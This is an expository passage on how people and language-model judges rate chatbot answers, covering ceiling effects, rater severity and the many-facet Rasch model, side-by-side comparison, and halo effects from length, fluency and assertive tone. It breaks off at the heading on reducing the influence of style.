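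Ratings of individual texts can cluster more tightly near the top of the scale. Lyu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *ConVAWG*, had people rate AI-written conversations depicting abuse of women and girls, which the researchers had created to study such abuse. Average ratings on six qualities, including coherence and realism, ranged from 4.57 to 4.75 out of 5, so a better method could have raised any of them by less than half a point.

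### Language models as judges

Language models that rate answers often give more scores near the top of the scale than people do. In the *ConVAWG* study, four model judges and a group of people scored how faithfully conversations depicted particular crimes. The judges gave an average of 5.00 to conversations that GPT-5.2 had written directly and 4.99 to those from the researchers' more elaborate method, while people gave 3.80 and 4.75. People saw a large difference that the judges' scores didn't show, though the comparison is approximate because people rated a smaller set of conversations. The researchers think the judges favoured short conversations that closely restated the brief.

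The model judges nevertheless agreed closely with people across the full dataset, averaging at least 0.925 on Gwet's AC2, an agreement statistic with a maximum of 1. AC2 tends to stay high when most items receive similar scores, so a high value is weak evidence that a judge can tell good work from excellent work.

*Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) examined model judges on pairs of answers in which one was known to be preferred. The preferred answers nearly always received high scores, often above 8 on a 1-to-10 scale, but the rejected ones scored only slightly lower, and ties were common. When the judges scored the same answer ten times, at least one score in five differed from the most common one. Because preferred and rejected answers score so closely, a one-point change can reverse their order.

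Scores sometimes cluster near the top of a scale because of the judge rather than the quality of the answers. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026), several models scored attempted solutions to research-level mathematics problems from 1 to 10. Scores from Qwen judges clustered near 10, while GPT-OSS judges spread their scores for the same solutions across the scale. If excellent solutions had caused the clustering, the GPT-OSS scores should have clustered there too. The paper attributes the clustering to overconfident scoring.

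How often judges give the maximum score also varies with the language of the evaluation. *Same Judgement, Different Scores* (2026) used an unusual scale from 0.74 to 1.48. Judges gave the maximum score 32% to 34% of the time in English, 39% in Japanese, 22% to 23% in Korean and 14% in Chinese. A fixed cutoff for an "excellent" answer would therefore mean different things in different languages.

### Remedies

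Harder prompts lower all the chatbots' scores and can reveal differences hidden by the ceiling. In the worked example, prompts hard enough to reduce the averages from 1.5 and 2.0 to 0 and 0.5 would cut the number of ratings needed from 340 to 100, if the quality gap stayed the same. *HelpSteer2* gave double weight to the most complex prompts when sampling. Helpfulness scores became more spread out, though a wider range of models probably contributed, and coherence scores remained crowded. Hard prompts also measure something different from everyday performance. A chatbot that is better at difficult tax questions may be no better at the recipes and emails most of its users want.

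Adding categories at the top of the scale can help without changing the prompts. Suppose users can click "excellent" as well as thumbs-up, and do so when perceived quality is above 2. Chatbots averaging 1.5 and 2.0 would then receive "excellent" 31% and 50% of the time, and comparing those shares would again need only about 100 ratings per chatbot. This works only if raters use the new category as intended. The Qwen judges had ten categories and their scores still clustered near the top, so extra numbers are not enough. Labels that describe a real difference, such as "correct" and "correct, with nothing important missing", should work better. Even good labels do little about politeness, since a polite rater may also choose "excellent" for an answer that doesn't deserve it.

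Written comments sometimes reveal differences that scores don't show. *Enabling Multi-Agent Systems as Learning Designers* (2025) compared AI systems that design learning activities. A model judge gave all of them nearly full marks on several criteria, and every difference between systems was less than 7% of the scale. Expert teachers' numerical ratings were also inconclusive, but their comments were more informative.

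The easiest remedy is to report the distribution of ratings instead of only the mean. ChatGPT and DeepSeek had the same average in Awan and colleagues' survey, but ChatGPT's ratings were more spread out, with more in the top category. Only seven DeepSeek users chose that category, so chance could explain the difference, but a reader who saw only the means would not know to investigate it. In *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026), people scored feedback that a language model and teaching assistants gave on students' work. The model had the higher average, and the distribution showed that it was also more consistent, with 79% of its feedback scoring 8 or above, compared with 62% of the assistants'.

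The distribution of ratings can reveal a ceiling but can't recover the differences hidden by it. Thumbs ratings have only two categories, so their distribution gives no more information than the approval rate. Reporting the share of thumbs-down can still make progress near the top easier to see. In the worked example, approval rises only from 93% to 98%, while the share of thumbs-down falls by about two-thirds, from 6.7% to 2.3%.

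## Scale compression and raters who use the scale differently

Adding categories to a rating scale lets raters show more differences between answers, but raters may not all use the categories in the same way. Rater severity is how strict a rater is compared with others judging the same answers. Central tendency is a preference for the middle of the scale, and extreme responding is a preference for its ends. Scale compression is the use of only a narrow part of the scale, wherever that part lies, so central tendency is one form of it.

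Suppose six people rate the same five answers, which run from worst (A) to best (E):

| Rater | A | B | C | D | E | Average | Standard deviation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uses the whole scale | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 3.0 | 1.4 |
| Strict | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| Lenient | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 3.8 | 1.2 |
| Central | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3.0 | 0.6 |
| Extreme | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 3.0 | 1.8 |
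| Compressed towards the top | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3.6 | 0.5 |

The strict and lenient raters stand out by their averages. The central and extreme raters have the same average as the rater who uses the whole scale, so their habits show up only in the standard deviation. The last rater never clicks 5 and gives C, D and E the same rating, even though a higher one is available.

Raters' habits in using the scale matter more in small groups. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2025) point out in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* that large testing companies employ many trained raters, most of whom apply the same standard. AI developers often hire smaller, temporary groups, in which a few unusual raters can change the results.

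### Averages that put chatbots in the wrong order

In the table, the lenient rater gives a 4 to the middling answer, C, while the strict rater gives a 4 to the best one, E. Averaging their ratings mixes these two meanings of a 4. Suppose all of chatbot X's answers are as good as C and all of chatbot Y's are as good as D. The lenient rater gives them 4 and 5, and the strict rater gives them 2 and 3, so both prefer Y. But if the lenient rater judges 80% of X's answers and only 20% of Y's, and the strict rater judges the rest, X averages 3.6 and Y averages 3.4.

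Differences in rater strictness distort comparisons between chatbots less when many raters receive answers at random, because each chatbot then gets a similar mix of strict and lenient raters. In *How to Evaluate a Summarizer* (2021), raters agreed poorly on the coherence of individual summaries, with a chance-corrected agreement of 0.22. But when the researchers split the ratings into halves with no raters or documents in common, the systems' average scores in the two halves correlated at 0.96.

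A safer design has the same rater judge every system's answer to a given question. Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, with professional translators who marked errors in machine translations instead of giving scores. They used nearly 140,000 ratings of short passages to simulate many evaluations, then checked how often a repeat ranked the systems in the same order wherever the original had found a significant difference. They strongly recommend the shared-rater design. It ensures that the same strict and lenient raters judge every system, and it also controls for raters who are strict only about certain subjects.

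Their recommendation of z-scores is weaker. A z-score is a rater's score minus that rater's average, divided by the rater's standard deviation. This removes differences in severity and spread, but it also treats every difference between raters' averages as a difference in how they use the scale. A fair rater who happened to receive bad answers would look strict, and the correction would raise their scores. Wang and Shah (2018), in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*, quote the programme chair of a machine learning conference who tried normalising reviewers' scores and generally found it "significantly harmful".

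Averages can mislead even when one person rates everything, because the steps of the scale may not be equal. Suppose a user gives chatbot X a 5 and a 2, and chatbot Y two 4s. Y has the higher average, 4 against 3.5. But if a 5 is worth 10 to this user, a 4 is worth 5 and a 2 is worth 2, X is worth more on average, 6 against 5. *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* (2022) shows that this reversal happens whenever the distortion in the ratings favours the worse system by more than the true gap. Careful wording can encourage people to treat the steps as equal, but researchers can't verify that they do.

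### Ratings that change on repetition

Raters are also inconsistent with themselves. The 65% of changed ratings that Elangovan and colleagues cite comes from an experiment by Jasberg and Sizov (2018), in *Neuroscientific User Models*. Sixty-seven people watched film and television trailers and rated five of them in five successive rounds. A person gave a trailer the same rating every time in 35% of cases, two different ratings in 50%, and three or more in 15%. The 65% is the share of person-trailer pairs in which the rating changed at least once in five rounds, so it probably overstates how often a single repeat would differ.

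Asking people to rate the same items too many times itself makes their ratings inconsistent. *Assessment of Prediction Techniques* (2017) had 110 people rate photographs repeatedly. Their ratings were stable from the second round to the fourth, but after that they seemed to rate at random. The fifth round of the trailer experiment may have inflated its figures for the same reason.

Elangovan and colleagues cite *I Like It... I Like It Not* (Amatriain, Pujol and Oliver, 2009), an early study of noise in ratings for recommendation systems, on the instability of middling ratings. These ratings may be less stable partly because a 3 can move up or down, while a 5 can only move down. People may also be surer about what they love and hate. Either way, a chatbot whose answers are mostly mediocre will get noisier ratings than one whose answers are plainly good or bad.

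This noise in people's ratings can change which system ranks first. In *Human Uncertainty and Ranking Error*, Sizov (2017) compared three simple ways of predicting ratings. The same people rated the same items in each round, but one of the three methods could rank best or worst depending on which round it was tested against.

Recent evidence from AI-written text looks better, but it is limited. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated the similarity of pairs of model answers on a five-point scale, then rated some pairs again after a substantial delay, with the answers in reverse order. They gave the same rating in 16 of 24 cases for overall similarity, 18 for form and 19 for meaning. Rating similarity is a different task from rating quality, so quality ratings could be more or less stable.

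### The many-facet Rasch model

Averaging more ratings reduces this noise, but correcting for severity requires a model of how raters choose categories, such as the many-facet Rasch model. In words, its equation is:

log[P(k) / P(k−1)] = answer quality − rater severity − difficulty of the attribute − threshold of category k

When the right side is zero, the rater is equally likely to choose category k or the one just below. Each extra unit, called a logit, multiplies the odds of choosing the higher category by about 2.7. Severity is positive for strict raters and negative for lenient ones. An attribute is one item on the rating form, such as completeness or grammar. Full marks may be harder to get on completeness than on grammar. A five-point scale has four thresholds, one for each step up.

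Suppose the thresholds for ratings of 2, 3, 4 and 5 are −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, and the attribute's difficulty is 0. A lenient rater has a severity of −1 and a strict rater has a severity of +1. Both read an answer with a quality of 1. For the strict rater, the log-odds of a 4 over a 3 are 1 − 1 − 0 − 0.5 = −0.5, so a 3 is more likely. For the lenient rater, the log-odds of a 5 over a 4 are 1 + 1 − 0 − 1.5 = 0.5, so a 5 is more likely. Repeating the calculation for other answers shows what quality each rating suggests:

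| Most likely rating | Quality, if the lenient rater gave it | Quality, if the strict rater gave it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | −1.5 to −0.5 | 0.5 to 1.5 |
| 4 | −0.5 to 0.5 | 1.5 to 2.5 |
| 5 | above 0.5 | above 2.5 |

Suppose the lenient rater gives one answer a 4 and the strict rater gives a different answer a 3. The 4 suggests a quality between −0.5 and 0.5, and the 3 suggests a quality between 0.5 and 1.5, so the answer with the lower rating is probably better. A single pair of ratings isn't conclusive, because even when an answer's quality is in the middle of the range for a rating, the rater would choose that rating only about 40% of the time.

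The model estimates the difference in two raters' severity from answers they have both rated. For a shared answer, the quality, difficulty and threshold are the same in both raters' equations, so subtracting one equation from the other leaves only the difference in severity, which is 2 logits here. If the lenient rater had seen only chatbot X's answers and the strict rater only chatbot Y's, we could not separate the raters' severity from the chatbots' quality. A third person who rated some answers from each set can also link the two raters.

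Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish suggest three to five raters per answer, with overlap between groups. The extra ratings cost money. Riley and colleagues, who wanted to rank systems rather than correct for individual raters, recommend spending a fixed budget on rating as many translations as possible once each.

Thumbs ratings from ordinary use are rarely enough to estimate how harshly each user rates, because each user rates answers that nobody else has seen. Wang and Shah note that when each person evaluates only one item, there is too little data to fit even very simple models of severity. A company comparing two versions of a chatbot can instead assign users to them at random, which balances severity on average without measuring it.

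The model also assumes that a rater is equally strict towards every answer and attribute, that the attributes reflect one underlying quality, and that ratings of the same answer are independent given the model's terms. In its basic form, all raters share the same thresholds. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish give each rater separate thresholds, which lets the model detect central tendency. If a rater's thresholds are 2 logits apart instead of 1, each middle category covers twice as wide a range of quality, and the rater uses the ends of the scale less often.

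### Correcting ratings of summaries

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish applied the model to data from an early OpenAI project that used human feedback to train models to summarise text. Fifteen trained raters had scored summaries of 639 news articles from 1 to 7 on coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality. The summaries came from 19 sources, including several models, human writers and a baseline that copied the first three sentences of the article.

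Three raters were consistently lenient and three were mostly strict. One of the strict raters also kept to the middle of the scale. T5, a model trained without human feedback, had the highest raw average of the AI systems. After correction for differences between raters, two models trained with human feedback ranked above both T5 and the human-written summaries. The researchers conclude that some systems had looked strong only because lenient raters scored them.

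There are reasons to doubt the new order. Most raters had scored all 19 summaries of each article they read, which should already have cancelled much of the difference in severity. The researchers also fitted the model to each system separately because they could not estimate one model for all of them, and scores from separate fits are comparable only if the fits share a zero point. Many raters gave mostly 7s, which leaves little information about differences between good summaries. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish call the analysis a proof of concept. The analysis is better evidence that the raters differed than that the human-feedback models were best.

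### Audits of model judges

Researchers have applied the same methods to language models that act as raters. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 models score 977 Portuguese exam essays from 0 to 1,000. The most lenient model averaged 30 points above the human reference scores and the strictest averaged 189 points below, a spread of 219 points. Yet each model's scores had a correlation of between 0.47 and 0.56 with the human scores. Correlation doesn't reflect severity, because subtracting 189 points from every score would leave it unchanged. On a set of English essays, the models' severity spanned 15% to 33% of the scale, while two trained people differed by about 1%.

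Severity matters most when someone reads a score on its own. With a pass mark of 600, one strict model failed 56% of all essays when the human reference would have passed them. Adjusting its scores using 100 human-scored essays cut this to 10%, but 16% of all essays then passed when they should have failed. Asking a model to score the same essay repeatedly made its scores more stable but no more accurate. Sunkavalli found no clear evidence that correcting for severity changed how judges ranked by agreement with people, though the test could have missed small changes.

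The audit also shows that noise in human scores can easily look like scale compression. On the Portuguese essays, the models averaged 62 points above the human scores for the weakest fifth and 216 points below them for the strongest fifth. Some of this would happen even without compression, because the essays with the highest human scores include some that were lucky, and a second rater would also tend to score those lower. To rule this out, Sunkavalli used one person's scores to sort the English essays and another person's to measure the gap. Compression remained on two of the four essay sets, disappeared on one and reversed on another. Adding a fixed number of points to every score can't correct compression where it is real.

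A model's severity can also change when its developer updates it. All five comparisons between model versions showed a shift. The largest, 133 points, would look like a sharp decline in essay quality to anyone unaware of the update. Scoring the same 20 essays with both versions was usually enough to detect four of the five shifts.

The severity of model raters may also depend on what they are rating. Sachdeva and Boudol placed nine models on a scale calibrated with people's ratings of hateful comments. All nine flagged hatefulness more readily than the median person, but they flagged it less readily on the items about dehumanisation, violence and genocide. Of the 90 combinations of model and item, 30 departed significantly from what a single severity for each model would predict. Reversing the order of the questions also made four of the models significantly less likely to choose the more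 hateful categories, and a single correction for each model would miss both effects.

Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, fitted one Rasch model to eight people's ratings of 1,600 summaries and another to 17 language models' ratings of the same summaries. The two sets of quality estimates correlated at 0.37, or 0.69 with only expert raters and the larger language models. To see which cases were hard to judge, they also measured how far individual ratings fell from what each Rasch model predicted. This measure correlated at only 0.145 between people and language models. The language models had particular trouble judging whether summaries were factually consistent with the article. Correcting for severity can therefore bring a language model's average rating into line with people's without making it reliable on the same cases.

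### Side-by-side comparison

Asking raters which of two answers is better removes the effect of rater severity without a statistical model. Strict and lenient raters must each pick one answer, so neither can raise or lower the scores of both. Comparison also avoids most ceiling effects, since a rater who would give both answers a 5 can still prefer one. Showing the answers in random order keeps either system from benefiting by always appearing first.

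People often compare more accurately than they score. In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (2014), people either scored or compared items in the same task. Rankings derived from scores usually had more errors than rankings people gave directly. But the advantage depends on the attribute. *How to Evaluate a Summarizer* found ranking more reliable than Likert scores for coherence but not for repetition, perhaps because raters had to rank summaries that had equally little repetition.

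Asking raters to compare answers directly can recover differences that a compressed scale hides. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), a model judge used only about 20 distinct scores and gave both answers the same score in 67% of pairs. When researchers asked it to compare tied answers that did differ in quality, it made a choice 97.9% of the time, and its accuracy was 78.5%.

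A forced choice between two equally good answers makes noise look like a preference, so it helps to allow ties. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that two model judges gave pairs of answers nearly the same scores, with average gaps of 0.19 and 0.36 on a 10-point scale. When asked to compare the answers, the judges still picked winners, but they often changed their choice when asked again. Elangovan and colleagues warn of a similar problem with people, who may choose "A is marginally better than B" when they have no strong opinion.

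Seeing two answers together may also change what people look for. In *Peering Through Preferences* (2023), people scored answers from 1 to 7, either one at a time or in pairs. The two sets of scores implied different preferences in 58% of 500 comparisons. Some mismatch is inevitable because a one-point change can turn a tie into a preference, but the researchers think people also attended to different qualities in the two formats.

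The main drawback of comparing answers is that it doesn't record how good either one is. If two answers about warfarin both wrongly call ibuprofen safe, one of them still wins. Comparison also doesn't record how much better the winner is. Chatbot X might beat chatbot Y on six questions out of ten because its prose is slightly nicer, while Y wins the other four because X makes dangerous mistakes. X has more wins, but most people would rather use Y. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, prove that, for this reason, no method using comparisons alone can systematically find the model people most prefer. They collected 25,000 judgments of how much people would pay for better answers, and adding this information to training improved models' performance on benchmarks.

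Even badly calibrated scores contain information that a ranking lacks. Wang and Shah imagine a lenient reviewer who scores from 0.6 to 1 and a strict one who scores from 0 to 0.4, each randomly assigned a different one of two items. Suppose the better item would get 0.9 from the lenient reviewer or 0.3 from the strict one, and the worse item 0.7 or 0.1. Picking the item with the higher score is right half the time, no better than guessing. But the gap is 0.8 when that choice is right (0.9 against 0.1) and only 0.4 when it is wrong (0.7 against 0.3). A rule that usually picks the higher score, and does so more often when the gap is larger, therefore beats guessing. One of their suggested formulas would be right about 54% of the time here. The gain is small, but they prove that there is always some gain, however the reviewers distort the scale, as long as each reviewer scores better items higher.

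Comparison also doesn't remove biases that affect the two answers differently, such as a preference for a fluent or confident style, and it may strengthen them. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) added distracting features, such as an assertive tone, to answers and found that this changed model judges' comparisons far more often than their separate scores. Coarse scores are hard to shift, which may explain part of the difference, but the separate scores also stayed accurate when the worse answer was the assertive one. *The Comparative Trap* (2024) likewise found that comparison can amplify model judges' preference for superficial features. Both studies tested models, so they don't show that people react the same way.

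Some designs keep the advantages of both ratings and comparisons. *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (2026) argues for combining thumbs ratings, which can be cheaper, with comparisons, which are better at separating close contenders. A company could use thumbs ratings to discard weak answers, then have people compare the rest. If it also needs to know how good the winners are, it can have the same person score every chatbot's answer to a question, as Riley and colleagues recommend. This cancels most of the difference in severity between raters and still provides scores.

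## Halo effects from fluency, length and confidence

Good writing can make an answer seem more accurate than it is, even in a side-by-side comparison. This is a halo effect, in which an overall impression or one conspicuous trait changes how people rate other traits. A reader who likes the clear layout of an answer about warfarin may also rate its facts highly without checking them.

Edward Thorndike, the psychologist who named the halo effect, studied military officers' ratings of other men and found that the correlations between different qualities were "too high and too even" (Thorndike, 1920). Across three raters, physique had an average correlation of 0.31 with intelligence, 0.39 with leadership and 0.28 with character. *Procedures in employment psychology*, an early textbook, gives his figures for one judge, whose ratings of 137 aviation cadets' physique and intelligence correlated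 at 0.51. Physique should be only weakly related to intelligence. The evenness was also suspicious, because real traits should be related to different degrees, while a general liking for a man would raise all his ratings together.

In *The Halo Effect*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) showed 118 students one of two seven-minute interviews with the same Belgian lecturer, who was warm and respectful towards students in one and cold and distrustful in the other. On an eight-point scale, students' liking for him averaged 5.48 after the warm interview and 3.18 after the cold one. Most students found his appearance and mannerisms appealing after the warm interview and irritating after the cold one. About half of the first group liked his accent, but very few of the second did. Another 34 students watched the interviews without sound and rated his looks and mannerisms almost the same in both, so these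 hadn't changed. Without sound, they couldn't judge whether his accent had.

Most students denied that liking or disliking the lecturer had affected their other ratings. Those who saw the cold interview tended to believe the reverse, that his looks, mannerisms and accent had made them dislike him. Asking raters is therefore a poor way to find out whether a chatbot's tone influenced them.

### True and illusory halo

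In 1981 the psychologist William Cooper distinguished true halo, where two traits are actually correlated, from illusory halo, where the rater's impression makes them seem correlated. Chatbot ratings probably contain some true halo, because better models tend to write more clearly and get more facts right. Ratings of clarity and accuracy would therefore correlate even if every rating were perfect.

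A high correlation between two ratings can't show which kind of halo caused it. Suppose ratings of clarity and accuracy each have a variance of 1, and a share h of that variance comes from the rater's general impression of the answer. If the real qualities correlate at ρ, and the impression is unrelated to either of them, the ratings correlate at

r = (1 − h)ρ + h

Very different situations then produce the same result:

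| Real correlation (ρ) | Share due to impression (h) | Correlation between ratings (r) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The 0.94 correlation between correctness and helpfulness ratings in *HelpSteer2* is ambiguous. Correct answers are usually more helpful, but annotators who found an answer helpful may also have assumed it was correct.

Differences in taste can also make ratings of separate traits correlate. Nisbett and Wilson imagine a football player who likes hearty men and admires brawn, and a drama student who likes witty men and admires a lean look. If hearty men tend to be brawny and witty men lean, each rater's scores for likability and looks will correlate, even though neither judgment influenced the other.

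The correlation between ratings is a poor guide to how closely the real traits are related. In *Does True Halo Affect Observed Halo?*, people rated sets of videotapes in which the real relationships between traits varied widely. Only extreme differences in those relationships reliably changed the correlations between the ratings. *Nature and consequences of halo error*, a critical review, recommends that applied researchers stop using measures of halo as outcomes, partly because nobody has separated the true and illusory parts of halo. So if a company redesigns its rating form and the correlation between clarity and accuracy ratings falls, it can't conclude that its ratings have improved.

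### Processing fluency and the design of a fair test

Processing fluency, the ease with which a person takes in information, may be one cause of illusory halo. According to *Illusory implications*, people tend to judge things more favourably when thinking about them feels easy. *Processing of veracity cues* describes an experiment by Reber and Schwarz in which people read true and false statements in black or yellow type on a white background. People judged the black statements true more often than chance, whether or not they were true, while their judgments of the yellow ones were at chance level.

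This evidence is weaker than it looks. *Multinomial models of the repetition-based truth effect* reports that repeating a statement reliably makes people more likely to believe it, but that studies of visual contrast have had mixed results. Many of these experiments also used isolated statements on subjects people knew little about. A chatbot that states its conclusion in its first and last sentences might benefit from repetition, but the experiments don't show that it does.

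Fluency is different from confidence. "Ibuprofen is safe with warfarin" and "Ibuprofen may be safe with warfarin" are equally easy to read, but the writer of the first sounds more certain.

A valid test of halo varies the style and keeps the content fixed. In *What is beautiful is still good*, photographs of the same faces received higher ratings for intelligence and trustworthiness after a beauty filter, and no participant rated both versions of the same image. A test also needs a measure of the truth that doesn't depend on the raters. *Exploring the relationships between first impressions and MMI ratings*, a study of admissions interviews, describes an experiment in which people rated students' faces. Attractiveness ratings correlated highly with the academic performance people expected, but not with the students' actual performance.

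Keeping the content fixed is harder with text. A model prompted to write more confidently may also add or change claims, so researchers have to check the facts in every version.

### Factual errors in assertive answers

Hosking and colleagues ran two tests on answers from models available in 2023. In one, they showed crowdworkers a question with an answer that the same model had written to a different question. The swap made the answer off topic but did not change its factual accuracy. Raters correctly marked the swapped answers down for relevance and not for repetition or refusal, but they also reported more factual errors and self-contradictions in them.

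The raters were paying attention, since they scored the mismatched answer below the one beside it more than 97% of the time. The researchers suspect that people quickly form an opinion of an answer, which then affects their judgment of each fault. Or some raters may have ticked "factually incorrect" to mean that this was the wrong answer to the question. To try to prevent this, the researchers told raters that correct but irrelevant information should pass on factuality.

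The other was the tone experiment, in which hidden instructions made the models sound authoritative or cautious. The crowdworkers who looked for errors could use Google or Wikipedia to check facts, and a different group rated how assertive each answer was. The researchers then carefully checked a sample of the answers themselves. These are the shares of answers in which each side found factual errors, leaving out refusals:

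| Version | Crowdworkers | Researchers | Crowdworkers' rate as a share of researchers' |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hesitant | 7.1% | 12.5% | 57% |
| Ordinary | 4.3% | 20.3% | 21% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 9% |

The crowdworkers ranked the three versions in the reverse of the order given by the researchers' error counts. The hesitant answers probably had fewer errors because they were shorter and made fewer claims. The researchers' order is uncertain because they checked only 300 answers across five versions, about 60 of each if divided evenly. They also knew what they were testing, and they don't describe their checks as strictly unbiased. But the gap for assertive answers is large enough that it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

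Ease of reading seems to have mattered less than tone. The other two versions used either simple or complex language. Crowdworkers found errors in 5.1% of the simple answers and 4.4% of the complex ones, while the researchers found them in 25.0% and 18.6%. The crowdworkers' rate was about a fifth of the researchers' for simple answers and about a quarter for complex ones. If fluency were the main reason crowdworkers missed errors, they should have missed a much larger share of them in the simple answers than in the complex ones.

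Assertiveness correlated at 0.68 with overall quality scores. Different people rated assertiveness and quality, so a single rater's impression can't explain the link. Many raters may have shared a preference for assertive prose, or better answers may have sounded more assertive, and the researchers don't settle which. The hidden instructions give better evidence about cause. Assertive answers scored slightly higher than ordinary ones, and hesitant answers scored lowest. However, the cautious instruction also made models refuse 24% of the time, compared with 3.5%, so the hesitant answers may have partly deserved their low scores.

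Factual errors and misrepresentations of the user's request each lowered the overall scores much less than refusals did. The researchers estimated these effects with a regression, which calculates how much each fault lowers the score when the other faults stay the same. Six of the ten faults lowered the score. The other four each appeared in less than 1% of answers, so the regression provides little information about their effects.

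Raters may have given factual errors little weight because they didn't mind them or because they didn't notice them. It is plausible that they didn't notice, since crowdworkers in the tone experiment missed most errors even when looking for them. People who had just checked an answer for faults also gave overall scores that followed those faults more closely than the scores of people who had not, which supports the same explanation. But some of them may have wanted their overall score to match the boxes they had ticked.

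### Length

Crowdworkers in the same study preferred longer answers, up to the point where repetition became a problem. That pattern alone doesn't show a bias, because longer answers often contain more useful information. Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, made the comparison more informative by planting errors. They had GPT-4 write 12 versions of an answer to each of 40 general questions, varying the length, factual accuracy and quality of English, and edited the answers that didn't follow instructions. The major errors were blatant, such as a recommendation to drink ten cups of coffee a day in an answer about stress.

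People compared the answers in pairs, and the researchers converted their choices into Elo ratings, a system from chess. An answer rated d points above another has an expected score of 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)) against it, where a win counts as 1 and a tie as a half.

| Version | Crowdworkers | Experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct, about 100 words | 1091 | 1162 |
| Correct, about 50 words | 970 | 1029 |
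| Several major errors, about 100 words | 1025 | 892 |
| Several major errors, about 50 words | 937 | 832 |

Among crowdworkers, the long answer with major errors had a 55-point lead over the short correct one, which implies an expected score of 58%. The experts preferred the short correct answer, giving it an expected score of 69%. These experts had at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country but did not specialize in the topics, so the crowdworkers' mistakes were not inevitable for non-specialists. A compulsory 20-second wait before submitting a choice did not solve the problem, and most people would need longer than that just to read two 100-word answers.

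In a second round, people judged accuracy, helpfulness and language separately. The long and short correct answers contained no factual errors, so their accuracy ratings should have been about equal. But the long answers led by 93 points among crowdworkers and 140 among experts, which implies expected scores of 63% and 69%. This looks more like a halo effect than the overall preference for long answers does, because extra detail can make an answer more helpful but can't make error-free facts more accurate. The expert figures are rough because experts judged only a small sample of the pairs.

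*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect of varying the explanation while keeping the answer fixed. In the study, 179 people estimated the probability that a model's answer to a multiple-choice or trivia question was correct. Some answers came with a long explanation (typically 64 to 115 words, depending on the model), some with a short one (24 to 34 words), and others with only a statement such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]". Short explanations made people more confident in the answer than the bare statement did, and long explanations raised their confidence further.

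The longer explanations did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their accuracy was scored as the chance that a person judges a randomly chosen correct answer more likely to be right than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing scores 0.5. People scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the bare statement, a difference that could easily be chance. They were estimating probabilities for answers from older models, including GPT-3.5, and the effect on thumbs ratings may be different. But the result shows that extra text can make people more confident in an answer without helping them judge whether it is correct.

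### Citations, formatting and warmth

There is less evidence on other features of style. In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) had people evaluate answers from several anonymised models in three rounds, using Likert scales and later checklists. Evaluators often confused correctness with relevance, consistency and groundedness (whether sources support the answer). Plausible citations and a coherent structure helped hide errors, and evaluators relied more on such surface cues as the tasks became denser. The study did not isolate the effect of citations, and the tasks and forms both changed between rounds, so fatigue is only one possible reason for the growing reliance on surface cues. A direct test would give people the same answer with real citations, with irrelevant ones and with none, then record how many opened the sources.

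Formatting, like length, can be useful. Numbered steps make a recipe easier to follow, and a usability rating should reflect that, but they don't make the oven temperature correct.

Warmth had a large effect on ratings of a person in Nisbett and Wilson's experiment, and it may help chatbots in a similar way. Hosking and colleagues cite research on programming questions in which people preferred ChatGPT's answers to human ones 39% of the time, although 52% of ChatGPT's answers contained errors. The researchers attributed the preference partly to a "chatty" style, but ChatGPT's answers were also wordier. To separate warmth from length, researchers would need to compare warm and neutral versions of each answer with the same facts and number of words.

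### When confidence is honest evidence

Style can affect ratings without biasing them. Clear writing is part of the quality of an explanation, and people who can't check a fact may reasonably take the writer's confidence into account, since a friend who says "I'm certain" is usually more reliable than one who says "I think so".

Confidence is evidence of accuracy only if it is more common in correct answers than in wrong ones. Suppose 70% of a chatbot's answers are correct. If it sounds certain in 90% of its correct answers and 30% of its wrong ones, then 87.5% of its certain-sounding answers are correct, and readers are right to trust them more. If it sounds certain in 90% of both, then 70% of its certain-sounding answers are correct, the same as its other answers, so readers can't use its tone to judge accuracy.

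The models that Steyvers and colleagues tested were closer to the second case by default. The models' internal probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, scoring 0.75 to 0.78 on the measure described above. People who read the models' ordinary explanations scored only 0.59 to 0.60, so the text conveyed little of that information. The researchers then simulated a chatbot whose wording reflects its confidence by keeping only the cases in which the wording ("not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure") matched the model's internal confidence. People's estimates became more accurate, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve, probably because knowing that an answer was doubtful didn't tell them which answer was right.

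In the experiment by Hosking and colleagues, an assertive tone was not evidence of accuracy, because it came from an instruction that had nothing to do with whether the model's facts were right. Good grammar is also weaker evidence of accuracy than it used to be. A human writer who makes spelling mistakes may have been careless with the facts too, but a language model can write equally well whether it is right or wrong.

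Halo can make ratings more accurate. *Exploring the relationships between first impressions and MMI ratings* cites research showing that this happens when the overall impression accurately predicts the specific quality being rated, and warns that controlling halo sometimes does more harm than good. For instance, raters who can't judge the logic of a legal answer may rate it more accurately by relying on a sound general impression than by guessing.

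### Reducing the influence of style

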